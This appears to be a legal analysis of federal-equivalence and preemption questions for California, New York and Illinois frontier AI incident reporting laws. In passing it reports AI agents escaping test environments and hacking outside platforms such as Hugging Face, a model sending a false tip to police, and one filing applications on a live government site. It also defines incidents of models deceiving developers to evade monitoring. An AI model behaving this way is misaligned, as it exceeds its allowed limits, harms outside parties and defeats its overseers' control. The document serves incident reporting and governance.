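# Federal-equivalence clauses and preemption challenges to state frontier AI incident reporting

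## The state reporting duty and the two ways federal law can replace it

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the companies building the most powerful AI models to tell a public authority when one of those models causes serious harm or escapes its developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. Federal law could replace SB 53's reporting duty in two ways, which people often confuse. California can choose to accept a federal reporting standard instead of its own (equivalence), or federal law can override the state's rule whether or not California agrees (preemption).

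SB 53 is a deliberately fairly modest law. Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts to work out a policy framework. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), the new bill was meant to implement that group's recommendations, and it relies on disclosure without prescribing particular safety standards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning. Legislating too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed, so the state starts by collecting evidence, including incident reports, from the companies that have it. The Legislature also wanted incident reports so that public authorities could respond when a model turns out to have a dangerous capability.

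### Who must report, and what

The reporting duty applies to every "frontier developer", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total, so a company can pass the threshold by building on a model that was below it. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework and regularly sending the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models in-house. The incident reporting duty is the same for all frontier developers regardless of revenue, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large ones.

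A critical safety incident is any of four events. The first is unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output), or alteration or theft of them, resulting in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The third is loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

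A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

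That is a high bar, and earlier drafts set a lower one. According to the Assembly committee, one of the changes that answered opponents' concerns limited some incident categories to events that actually result in harm. So the theft of a model's weights does not trigger a report if nobody gets hurt. A model's escape from a test environment into someone else's systems probably doesn't either, unless the model deceived its developer along the way and the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Governor of California's office, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), pointed to dozens of recent incidents in which models left their testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. The office recommended expanding incident reporting in the same November announcement, but the statutory definition stands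 for now.

Reports go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES, the state's disaster agency. Developers file them confidentially through a secure portal, which the agency links from its page on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and members of the public can use the same portal. The required contents are brief:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
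- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model

The act does not require a root-cause analysis or a plan to prevent a repeat. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report, but does not have to.

A developer ordinarily has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. The Assembly committee's synopsis counts the 15 days from the incident itself, which is not what the Legislature enacted. The two dates could be far apart when the incident consists of a model hiding something from the people who run it. The act doesn't define "discovering", so a company that spends two weeks investigating an odd log entry has some room to argue about when the 15 days began.

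If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority need not be Cal OES. It is a little unclear whether this disclosure replaces the 15-day report. The 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour one, and the committee's synopsis joins the two with "unless", as if a developer owed one or the other. But the act does not expressly excuse the later report, and a call to the police does not give Cal OES the information it is supposed to review, so a cautious developer would also file the 15-day report.

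Cal OES must review every report a developer submits. The agency or the state attorney general may send reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly public account with anonymized and aggregated information.

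New York and Illinois built on California's design, with tighter deadlines. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of a critical safety incident, but it gives developers 72 hours to report and sends the reports to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, which leaves less room for a slow investigation than California's wording. Illinois also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief, as the law firm Skadden explains in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and its developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

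### Equivalence

A federal-equivalence clause in state law lets a company satisfy a state duty by meeting a federal standard the state has accepted. Under SB 53, Cal OES may adopt a regulation, called a designation, that names a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then file a declaration of intent, notifying Cal OES that it will comply through the designated federal standard.

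California gives up very little by letting a designated federal standard replace its own reporting rule. Cal OES may decline to designate anything, and it must revoke a designation once the federal document stops meeting the act's conditions. The ordinary state rule still applies to any developer that has not filed a declaration. If a developer files one and then fails to meet the federal standard, it violates the California act, so the state can act on a missed federal report even if the federal agency does not.

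California may stop receiving incident reports, because a federal standard can qualify without requiring anyone to send the state a copy. New York adopted the same arrangement but requires a developer using the federal route to send its incident reports to the state at the same time as it sends them to federal authorities.

### Preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law by statute, and a federal agency can do so by regulation if Congress has given it that authority. If the parties dispute whether a state rule is preempted, a court decides, mostly by asking what Congress intended. Lawyers distinguish three forms of preemption.

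Express preemption occurs when a federal statute explicitly displaces state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. A similar provision for incident reporting would forbid states to require such reports from AI developers. People would still argue about how far the provision reached, but it would be clear that Congress meant to displace some state law.

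Field preemption can apply without such a sentence, where federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that a court infers Congress left the states no room even for rules that agree with the federal ones. In 2012 the Supreme Court relied on field preemption to strike down an Arizona law that made it a state crime for certain noncitizens not to carry registration papers, which federal law already required them to carry. A state reporting rule could therefore be preempted even if it copied a federal rule word for word.

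Conflict preemption is narrower because it displaces a state rule only to the extent that the rule conflicts with federal law. Sometimes a company cannot obey both laws. For example, a generic drug maker cannot strengthen a warning label to satisfy state law when federal law requires the label to match the brand-name drug's. In other cases, a company could obey both, but the state rule would obstruct federal goals. The Supreme Court found this kind of conflict in 2000, when it blocked a state-law claim that a carmaker should have installed a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraint systems. An AI developer might be unable to obey both laws if a federal secrecy order forbade it to describe an incident that California required it to describe. SB 53 lets developers redact sensitive material from the documents they publish,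 but that right does not extend to incident reports.

Whether a federal standard is a minimum or a maximum matters as much as which form of preemption applies. A federal minimum, or "floor", lets states require more, just as the federal minimum wage lets California set a higher one. A federal maximum, or "ceiling", prevents states from requiring more. Federal meat inspection law, for example, bars states from imposing slaughterhouse requirements that add to or differ from the federal ones, and in 2012 the Supreme Court used it to strike down California's stricter rules on pigs that cannot walk. If a federal law gave AI developers 15 days to report, New York could still require reports within 72 hours if the federal rule were a minimum, but not if it were a maximum. Congress could also require very little of developers, or nothing, and still forbid states to require more.

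Equivalence and preemption apply to different kinds of federal documents. Cal OES can designate nonbinding federal guidance as equivalent if its reporting standards are strong enough. That guidance could not preempt a state rule, because only federal action with the force of law can do so. A federal statute can preempt California's reporting duty without imposing a similar one.

SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The Supremacy Clause would produce that result anyway, but the words "to the extent", together with a separate clause that preserves the rest of the act if a court strikes down one part, make it harder to argue that the reporting duty must become unenforceable if another provision does. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body, a much narrower exception that depends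 on the contract's terms.

### Who holds which power

Four public bodies matter most, apart from the courts:

- Cal OES receives incident reports and decides whether to designate a federal standard.
- The California attorney general enforces the reporting duty, and is the only official who can sue for the act's civil penalties.
- The US Justice Department can ask a federal court to strike down a state law, and has an AI Litigation Task Force for that purpose, set up under an executive order of December 2025.
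- Congress can write a federal reporting duty, an express ban on state ones, or both.

Suppose Congress required developers to report the same incidents to a federal agency within ten days and did not mention state law. Unless a court read the statute as occupying the whole field, a developer would owe two reports, because SB 53's duties apply in addition to those under other laws. If Cal OES then designated the federal statute and the developer filed its declaration, the federal report would also satisfy California. It might not satisfy New York, whose office would have to find a ten-day deadline substantially equivalent to a 72-hour one. If the federal statute also forbade states to require incident reports from AI developers, California's duty would end for every developer at once, whether or not Cal OES had designated the statute, and the state attorney general could no longer sue a developer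 for failing to report to the federal agency.

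## What the equivalence clause says and where it came from

The equivalence clause takes up the last three subdivisions of section 22757.13, the part of SB 53 that contains the incident reporting duty. Subdivision (h) lets Cal OES designate a federal standard, subdivision (i) lets a developer comply by meeting that standard, and subdivision (j) requires Cal OES to withdraw a designation that no longer qualifies. New York and Illinois copied much of this wording but changed a few phrases, and those changes have quite large effects.

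### Which federal standards qualify

Under subdivision (h), Cal OES "may adopt regulations" designating one or more federal documents, but it doesn't have to. SB 53 sets no deadline for a designation and gives developers no right to one, so Cal OES could agree that a federal rule is as strong as California's and still decline to designate it. Legislators seem to have thought that the power might go unused. In its summary of the bill for the full Assembly, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relayed an estimate of the agency's costs that included adopting regulations only "if warranted".

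The phrase "adopt regulations" means that Cal OES has to designate a federal standard through formal rulemaking and can't do it by writing a letter or posting a notice online. Rulemaking is slower but gives the public a chance to object.

The agency can designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents. Guidance is official advice that nobody has to follow. Accepting it made sense in 2025 because Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI safety, and the federal body that worked most directly with developers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested models under voluntary agreements. The Legislature wrote that a qualifying document "imposes or states" its standards because guidance can't impose anything. But if a developer elects to comply through a guidance document, that federal advice would become an enforceable obligation in California.

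A private agreement between a developer and a federal agency is not on the list, and neither is a foreign or international standard.

The federal document's incident reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. "Substantially" allows differences in detail, though the act doesn't specify how large they can be, and Cal OES would have to work that out for each document. "Or stricter" means a federal 72-hour deadline would not fail merely for differing from California's 15 days. The benchmark is everything section 22757.13 requires of a developer, including the 24-hour disclosure of imminent dangers and the ordinary report to Cal OES.

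Under the clause, the federal document does not need to require reports to California. Without this provision, Cal OES might have had to reject almost any federal standard, because section 22757.13 most plainly requires a report to Cal OES. But the provision could cause the state to lose track of incidents. Cal OES's annual public account covers the incidents it has reviewed, so an incident reported only to a federal agency might never appear there. The attorney general would also find it harder to notice a missing report.

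Finally, the document must be "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk". Any one of those purposes is enough, but "catastrophic risk" has the act's own narrow meaning. A federal rule that made companies disclose hacks in order to protect investors would probably fail this condition, even if the hackers had stolen a frontier model's weights. A general cybersecurity rule is harder to classify, since one of the catastrophes SB 53 covers is a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. (The word "the" before "catastrophic risk" is a little odd, because the subdivision hasn't mentioned any particular risk. It probably means catastrophic risk in general.)

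### How a developer uses a designation, and how it ends

Under subdivision (i), a developer that wants to use a designated standard declares its intent to Cal OES. The act doesn't provide for the agency to approve or refuse the declaration. After making the declaration, the developer counts as complying with section 22757.13 "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard, until it withdraws the declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation.

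Subdivision (j) shifts from "may" to "shall", so Cal OES must revoke a designation once the federal document stops meeting the conditions in subdivision (h). This could happen if a federal agency weakened or withdrew its rule. It could also happen if the Legislature expanded California's own reporting duty, which is the benchmark, because an unchanged federal standard that matched the old duty might fall short of the new one. The act sets no timetable for revoking a designation and gives developers no grace period in which to resume filing with the state.

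### What a federal standard cannot replace

A developer that complies through a federal standard satisfies "this section", meaning section 22757.13, and nothing else in SB 53.

Most of the act's other duties are in section 22757.12. A large frontier developer must still publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The framework must address how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so even a developer that reports only to a federal agency must tell the public something about how it handles them. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, so a company whose framework promised to report incidents to Cal OES might have to keep doing so, or amend the framework, after switching to federal reporting.

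Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Smaller developers need to report only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A separate rule forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models.

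The equivalence clause does not cover a large developer's duty to send Cal OES a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. This duty is in section 22757.12, but it is easy to mistake for part of the incident reporting rules because section 22757.13 requires Cal OES to create a confidential channel for the summaries. A large developer that reported its incidents elsewhere would therefore still send Cal OES some safety information.

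A federal reporting standard also doesn't affect the act's whistleblower protections, which are in California's Labor Code. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish such an employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous complaints.

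These protections could matter more for a company on the federal route. If such a company hid an incident from the federal agency, it would also violate the state act. A covered employee with reasonable cause to believe this had happened could tell the California attorney general, and state law would protect that employee from retaliation. That partly makes up for the reports that California would no longer receive.

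### SB 53's other provisions on federal law

The equivalence clause is one of several provisions in which the Legislature accommodated federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but its duties otherwise add to those under other laws, so a developer that wants to avoid filing twice needs the clause.

The exception for federal contracts applies only where the act "strictly conflicts" with a contract's terms. Suppose a developer ran a model for the Defense Department under a contract that forbade it to disclose incidents on military networks. Reporting such an incident to Cal OES would breach the contract, so the developer would not have to report it. The developer would still have to report incidents in its commercial service, and a contract that only made state reporting inconvenient would not trigger the exception. In principle, though, federal agencies could write secrecy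 terms into many contracts and exempt incidents from state reporting, developer by developer, without action by Congress.

Lawful federal government activity doesn't count as a catastrophic risk under the act. Harm from a lawful military use of a model would therefore not be reportable as a catastrophic risk that had materialized. A loss of control that killed someone during the same operation could still be reportable, because that category of incident doesn't depend on the definition of catastrophic risk.

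By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who the act covers. The department must consider similar federal thresholds, and align with a definition in a federal law or regulation where that fits the act's purposes. It can only recommend changes, and it does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident. A federal definition of "frontier model" could therefore enter California law fairly easily, while a federal definition of "incident" would need the equivalence clause or a new bill.

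SB 53 itself preempts any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Where the clause came from

The enacted wording of SB 53's equivalence clause probably dates from the amendments of September 5, 2025, a week before the Assembly voted. The clause gives its powers to Cal OES, but in July the bill had developers reporting to the state attorney general. That month the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold and a provision on incidents that present an imminent threat, among other changes. The September amendments moved the reports to Cal OES, according to the Senate's floor analysis, which still quoted the bill's author and sponsors describing reports to the attorney general.

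Legislators received very little explanation of the equivalence clause. For a September 11 hearing, the Assembly committee listed thirteen ways the bill had been narrowed to meet opponents' concerns, such as dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but the list did not include the clause. The committee described it elsewhere in a short paragraph, adding that it "may lay the framework for a national standard for adverse event reporting". The Senate's floor analysis didn't mention it.

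The committee's remark suggests that one purpose of the clause was to give federal officials a model. If they wrote a rule at least as strong as California's, developers could follow that rule alone. The other plausible purpose was to respond to companies that feared having to satisfy several governments at once.

OpenAI had made that complaint a few weeks earlier. On August 11, 2025, Lehane (2025), its chief global affairs officer, asked Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency, such as CAISI. The Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Lehane wanted to avoid duplicate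 and inconsistent rules, and argued that national bodies could carry out tests that a state could not, including those that need sensitive information and national security expertise.

California enacted a much narrower clause than OpenAI had proposed. It covers only section 22757.13, while OpenAI had asked for relief from state requirements generally. Under OpenAI's proposal, signing a code or an agreement would have been enough. SB 53 instead requires the developer to meet a federal standard that Cal OES has already judged strong enough. The EU code cannot qualify because it isn't federal. OpenAI's agreement with CAISI does not qualify either, because it is not a law, a regulation or a guidance document.

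The letter may still have prompted the clause. The timing fits, and Lehane and Newsom both used the phrase "compliance pathway", but the phrase is fairly common and the legislative analyses don't connect the letter to the clause. OpenAI also wasn't alone in wanting federal rules. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told the committee that frontier AI safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level". The clause looks more like a small, guarded response to a general industry complaint than an adoption of OpenAI's plan.

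A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly came closer to what OpenAI wanted. It would have let a developer with a suitable safety protocol satisfy one of the bill's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements, or by making a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI later took a different position in California, where it asked for more regulation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August 2026 in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

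*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) gives the clearest official account of the clause. Newsom wrote that if the federal government adopted standards that "maintain or exceed" SB 53's protections, California would need to act so that businesses did not face duplicate or conflicting rules. In his view, the clause already did this for incident reporting. Beyond incident reporting, he encouraged the Legislature to align state law with future federal standards while keeping the "high bar" that SB 53 had set. He seems to have seen the clause as a first step toward wider alignment, provided that federal rules were no weaker.

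A court would probably give the message limited weight, since Newsom wrote it after the Legislature had voted. It is better evidence of how his administration meant to use the clause. But his term ends in January 2027, and his successor's administration may well be the one to decide whether to designate anything.

### The New York and Illinois versions

Both New York and Illinois have an equivalence clause. New York's came with text borrowed from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the original RAISE Act or replace all of it with SB 53's language, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, settled on a version that used much of the California text and kept several of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed those amendments on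 March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

In New York, the office that designates federal standards is part of the Department of Financial Services. As in California, it "may adopt regulations", and the conditions are nearly word for word the same, but the benchmark is different. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a federal standard to match "subdivision three" of the reporting section, which contains the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines, and a developer that uses the federal route satisfies only that subdivision. The section also contains the duty to send summaries of internal-use risks, which the federal route might have covered too if legislators had copied California's phrase "this section" instead of naming one subdivision.

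IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide from an insurance publisher, explains that New York also requires copies of federal incident reports. This closes the information gap that California left open. A developer would write one report and send it to two places. That seems better for the state than California's approach, and it adds almost no work for the developer.

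Illinois departed further from the California model. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The clause is headed "Interoperability" in the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final act. Under that version, the state's emergency management agency "shall" designate qualifying federal documents on its website after consulting the attorney general, without adopting a regulation.

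The Illinois conditions are much harder to meet than California's, although the Illinois clause sounds more generous to developers. Besides requiring strong incident reporting, the federal document must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act. It must also require large developers to undergo independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's account of the enacted law, confirms that federal requirements must cover incident reporting, risk mitigation and audits.

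Under the engrossed bill, a developer complies with the whole Illinois act to the extent that it meets such a federal standard, so the relief could also extend to safety frameworks and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster describes the effect a little more cautiously, saying that meeting the federal standard satisfies the "corresponding" state requirements.

| | California | New York | Illinois (engrossed bill) |
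|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency, consulting the attorney general |
| Optional or mandatory | Optional | Optional | Mandatory if a federal document qualifies |
| Form of designation | Regulation | Regulation | Notice on the agency's website |
| What the federal document must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, risk mitigation and independent audits |
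| What the developer can satisfy through it | Section 22757.13 | The incident reporting subdivision | The whole act |
| Copies of federal reports to the state | Not required | Required | Not required |

Because of these differences, a standard accepted in California might not be accepted in New York or Illinois. A federal law that dealt only with incident reporting could qualify in California and New York but would give a developer no relief in Illinois, however strict it was.

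## How California would decide that a federal standard is equivalent

A Cal OES official who set out to designate a federal standard would almost certainly be the first to try. There is no sign, as of early December 2026, that the agency has adopted a designation or proposed one. The Cal OES reporting page directs developers to the state's own portal and mentions no federal alternative. State leaders have also spent the autumn arguing that Washington has produced very little worth accepting. In September Newsom wrote of "inaction by Congress" in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), and in November the Governor of California's office accused the federal government of leaving AI regulation to the companies themselves. (The state agency that wrote the recommendations released that day had consulted Cal OES about them.)

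A designation would be hard to miss, because Cal OES would have to announce it in advance. State agencies publish proposed rules in the *California Regulatory Notice Register* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the California Office of Administrative Law. Finished rules then go on the same office's list of *Proposed Regulations Under Review*. An annual *Rulemaking Calendar* (2026) lists the rulemaking that agencies plan.

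### The steps and how long they take

California's Administrative Procedure Act sets the procedure for nearly all state regulations, and SB 53 doesn't exempt designations from it.

1. Cal OES publishes a notice with the proposed text, its reasons and an estimate of the economic effects. The public has at least 45 days to comment, and Cal OES must hold a hearing if anyone asks for one in time.
2. If Cal OES changes the text after reading the comments, it must allow at least 15 more days for comment on the changes. A change that the public could not have seen coming requires a new 45-day period.
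3. Cal OES answers the objections in writing and sends the whole file to the Office of Administrative Law (OAL), the state body that reviews other agencies' regulations. This step has no minimum time, but the file must reach OAL within a year of the notice.
4. OAL has 30 working days to approve or reject the regulation, a limit that the trade magazine Pumps & Systems (2017) mentioned when the state was tightening its safety rules for oil refineries.

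OAL checks, among other things, that the agency has the legal authority to adopt the rule, that the rule is consistent with the statute, and that the people who must follow it can understand it. It would not decide for itself whether a federal standard is as strong as California's.

If Cal OES published a proposal on December 18, 2026, comments could close on February 1, 2027. If the agency took only two weeks to answer them and changed nothing, OAL would have until about the end of March to review the regulation. California regulations normally take effect at the start of a quarter, and one filed in late March would take effect on July 1 unless Cal OES showed good cause for an earlier date. So even a quick and uncontroversial designation would probably take effect months after the New York and Illinois laws do, and under a new governor.

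Controversial rules take longer. The California Air Resources Board approved a regulation on corporate climate disclosures at a hearing on February 26, 2026, and sent it to OAL on May 20 (CARB, 2026). The board then withdrew it and released changes for a 15-day comment period that ended on August 11, about five and a half months after the hearing. Cal OES's own rulemaking experience is mostly routine. For example, the amendments to its emergency management rules that OAL approved in May 2021 included replacing the agency's old name with its current one (Cal OES, 2021).

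Cal OES could try to move faster with an emergency regulation, which OAL reviews in ten days, but it would have to show that it needed the rule immediately to avoid serious harm. Saving a developer from filing two reports is unlikely to meet that standard.

Developers can start the process with a petition, since anyone may petition a California agency to adopt a regulation. The agency then has 30 days to either deny the petition in writing, with reasons, or schedule a public hearing. A petition can't force a designation, but it would put the agency's view of a particular federal document on the record.

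### When the federal document changes

Federal standards for AI are changing quickly, but the text of a designation is fixed. The most relevant federal guidance so far is labeled "Ver 1.0", and according to the document, new technical solutions are expected to keep changing the details. The official therefore has to decide whether to designate the document as it stands on a given date or "as amended".

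Designating a dated version of a federal document is legally safer than designating the document "as amended". When a California regulation incorporates an outside document, state rules require the regulation to identify it by title and date, so that the public knows what it is commenting on. Those rules probably apply to a designation too, because a developer that elects the federal route can violate California law by failing to meet the federal text. If Cal OES designated a document "as amended", a federal agency could change a California obligation without notice or comment in California.

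If Cal OES designates a dated version of a federal standard and the federal agency later issues version 2.0, a developer that follows the new text might no longer meet the designated one, even if the new text is better. Cal OES would need another rulemaking to designate the new version.

If a federal agency replaced a designated standard with a weaker version that no longer qualified, SB 53 would oblige Cal OES to revoke the designation. But repealing a regulation generally takes the same notice, comment and review as adopting one, and developers could keep relying on the designation in the meantime. Cal OES could reduce this problem by providing in the original regulation that the designation lapses automatically when the federal agency withdraws or replaces the standard. Developers would then have to resume filing with the state at short notice, but California would not spend months accepting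 a standard it had already judged too weak.

### A test drawn from the statute

To decide whether a federal standard is "substantially equivalent", it seems best for an official to ask whether each incident that a developer must report to California would also reach a federal authority, at about the same time and with about the same information. The official could instead compare the state and federal rules line by line, or ask whether they are about equally demanding overall. The overall comparison is risky because a federal rule that missed the most dangerous incidents could still pass by being very strict about minor ones. The wording of section 22757.13, which CounselStack reproduces in full, supports dividing the incident-by-incident test into six questions.

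California requires every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue. A federal standard that covers fewer companies may still be usable, because any developer outside it stays under the state rule. The official should worry more about a standard that covers only some of a developer's work, such as government contracts.

The federal document should cover all four kinds of critical safety incident, but it can leave out whatever California leaves out. For example, AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, shows that "catastrophic risk" excludes a model repeating information that is already public in a similar form, and harm the model did not materially contribute to. The federal document also needn't cover less powerful models, since California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving them.

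California's benchmark for reporting speed is 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life. The official has to check when the federal clock starts as well as how long it runs. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model being tested sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. That was fairly prompt counted from detection, but the police complained of a delay of roughly two months.

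The contents of the report are the easiest test for a federal standard to pass, because California requires so little. Almost any serious reporting form would cover most of the required information, and one added question would cover internal use of the model.

A federal standard doesn't have to be binding, since guidance can qualify, but it must be definite enough that a developer could fail to meet it. The California attorney general could not enforce a recommendation to "consider notifying the government where appropriate."

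To decide whether the federal document aims at catastrophic risk, the official would look at its stated purpose and perhaps at how the federal agency uses the reports.

Cal OES may designate "one or more" federal documents, but each one apparently has to qualify by itself, because the text uses the singular in describing what "the law, regulation, or guidance document" must do. That would make it difficult to combine two incomplete documents.

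### Four federal documents

Four existing federal documents come closest to the subject.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 federal law, will require critical infrastructure companies to report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) once its implementing rule takes effect. Companies will have 72 hours to report substantial cyber incidents and 24 hours to report ransom payments, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

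A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models before release.

On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

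The last is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance published in October 2026. It was written by CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

| Test | CIRCIA | June 2026 framework | Accord | *Key Practices* |
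|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Partly passes: critical infrastructure companies | Cannot be judged: text withheld | Fails: six signatories | Mostly passes: organizations training or evaluating highly capable AI agents |
| Which events | Fails: cyber incidents only | Cannot be judged | Fails: concerns controls and audits | Partly passes: omits misuse and outside theft |
| How fast | Partly passes: 72 hours, but no 24-hour rule for danger to life | Cannot be judged | Fails: sets no reporting standard | Depends on whether its notice practice matches 15 days and 24 hours |
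| What content | Passes | Cannot be judged | Fails: sets no reporting standard | Probably passes: asks for more than California |
| Binding or definite | Will bind once the rule takes effect | Voluntary; terms unknown | Voluntary agreement; coming standards may differ | Voluntary guidance, which is allowed |
| Aims at catastrophic risk | Doubtful | Cannot be confirmed | Probably passes | Probably passes |

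None of them qualifies today. Their faults are different, though, and some are easier to repair than others.

#### CIRCIA

No one has to report incidents under CIRCIA until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed Congress's deadline for the rule and then expected to finish it by September 2026, according to SC Media. In late September, Poireault (2026) found in *US* that key details remained uncertain. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, according to *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), a blog post from the email security company Paubox. The rule was still there on November 10, when Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that CISA was adding more technical detail to its existing incident form. The White House review also gives companies a last opportunity to lobby for changes, as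 the law firm Wiley points out in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

CISA's 2024 proposed rule under CIRCIA would cover most sizable companies in sixteen sectors, including information technology, so it would probably cover the largest AI developers. If hackers stole a developer's model weights, the rule would probably require a report within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt, which is stricter than California's rule.

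CIRCIA would miss most of the other incidents that California's law covers. A chatbot that helps someone culture a dangerous pathogen hasn't caused a cyber incident. If a model broke out of a test and attacked a hospital's computers, the hospital, as the victim, would have to report the cyber incident, but the developer might not. The final rule is unlikely to close these gaps, because they exist due to CIRCIA being a law about cyber incidents.

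#### The October guidance

*Key Practices* comes closest to qualifying. It centers on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. *Key Practices* also covers near-misses, which create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

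The federal definition is much broader than California's definition for models that escape or disobey. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's mandatory threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* from GovAI, an AI governance think tank. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found that no breakout so far had clearly met it. The Hugging Face attack easily fits the federal definition. Hoefer describes another episode that probably fits too, in which an Anthropic model couldn't load the practice copy of a visa form and submitted 20 incomplete applications on the live State Department website.

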